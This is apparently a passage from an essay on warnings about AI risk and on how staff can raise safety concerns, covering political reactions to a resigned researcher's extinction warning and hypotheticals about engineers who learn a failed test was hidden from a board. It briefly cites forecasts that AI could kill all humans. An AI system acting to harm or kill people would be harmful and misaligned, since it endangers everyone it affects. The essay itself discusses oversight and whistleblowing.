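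Politicians responded more widely than they had to earlier staff warnings, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Dozens of members of Congress called for action. Their proposals included a compulsory off switch, a select committee and a ban on superintelligence, but Republican leaders in the House gave no sign of urgency, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (ABC News, 2026) reported that within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that development should slow down. Late that month President Trump, who has called fears about AI a "hoax", signed an agreement under which the companies largely police themselves.

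Other critics were less sweeping. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that they thought Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach". In a letter quoted in Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’* (2026), Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest while warning that its product might kill them.

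The critics have a point, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way an investigator can check a test log. But Coxon was partly describing his colleagues' beliefs, and they confirmed what he said about them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly called him correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

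Hubinger said this without resigning, so it may not have been very risky to say at Anthropic. Coxon's departure mainly drew attention to the message, and it meant Anthropic could no longer hear from him in meetings. Suppose only three of a company's ten safety reviewers would object to a risky launch, but all three have already resigned in protest over an earlier one. If the company replaced them with people who think like the other seven, nobody will object, and the chief executive may take the silence as reassurance.

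### News that only three people know

Suppose three engineers know that someone removed a failed test from the results sent to the board, and the launch is a week away. An anonymous report would leave their manager with only three suspects. They could get only three signatures on a petition unless they told colleagues who weren't allowed to know.

If one of them resigned, the company could no longer dismiss her, but her confidentiality agreement would still bind her. Outside the legally protected channels, she could say she had left over safety but not what had happened. To the public, that would sound much like Coxon's warning, and the company could answer it with a general statement about its commitment to safety. She would also lose access to the logs that prove her case.

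The three would be safer if they reported together under their own names. They are a tiny part of the company, but nobody else understands the test, so firing all three would be expensive and look suspicious. This works only if each of them trusts the other two, because an engineer reveals her plan when she asks a colleague to join her.

An outside body could help most if it could demand the company's complete test results. The board could then check the logs instead of relying on an anonymous engineer's word. NASA's system for pilots has no such power, since it analyses what people choose to send. The body would also have to act within the week, and if it had never asked that company for test results before, the manager would still suspect the same three people.
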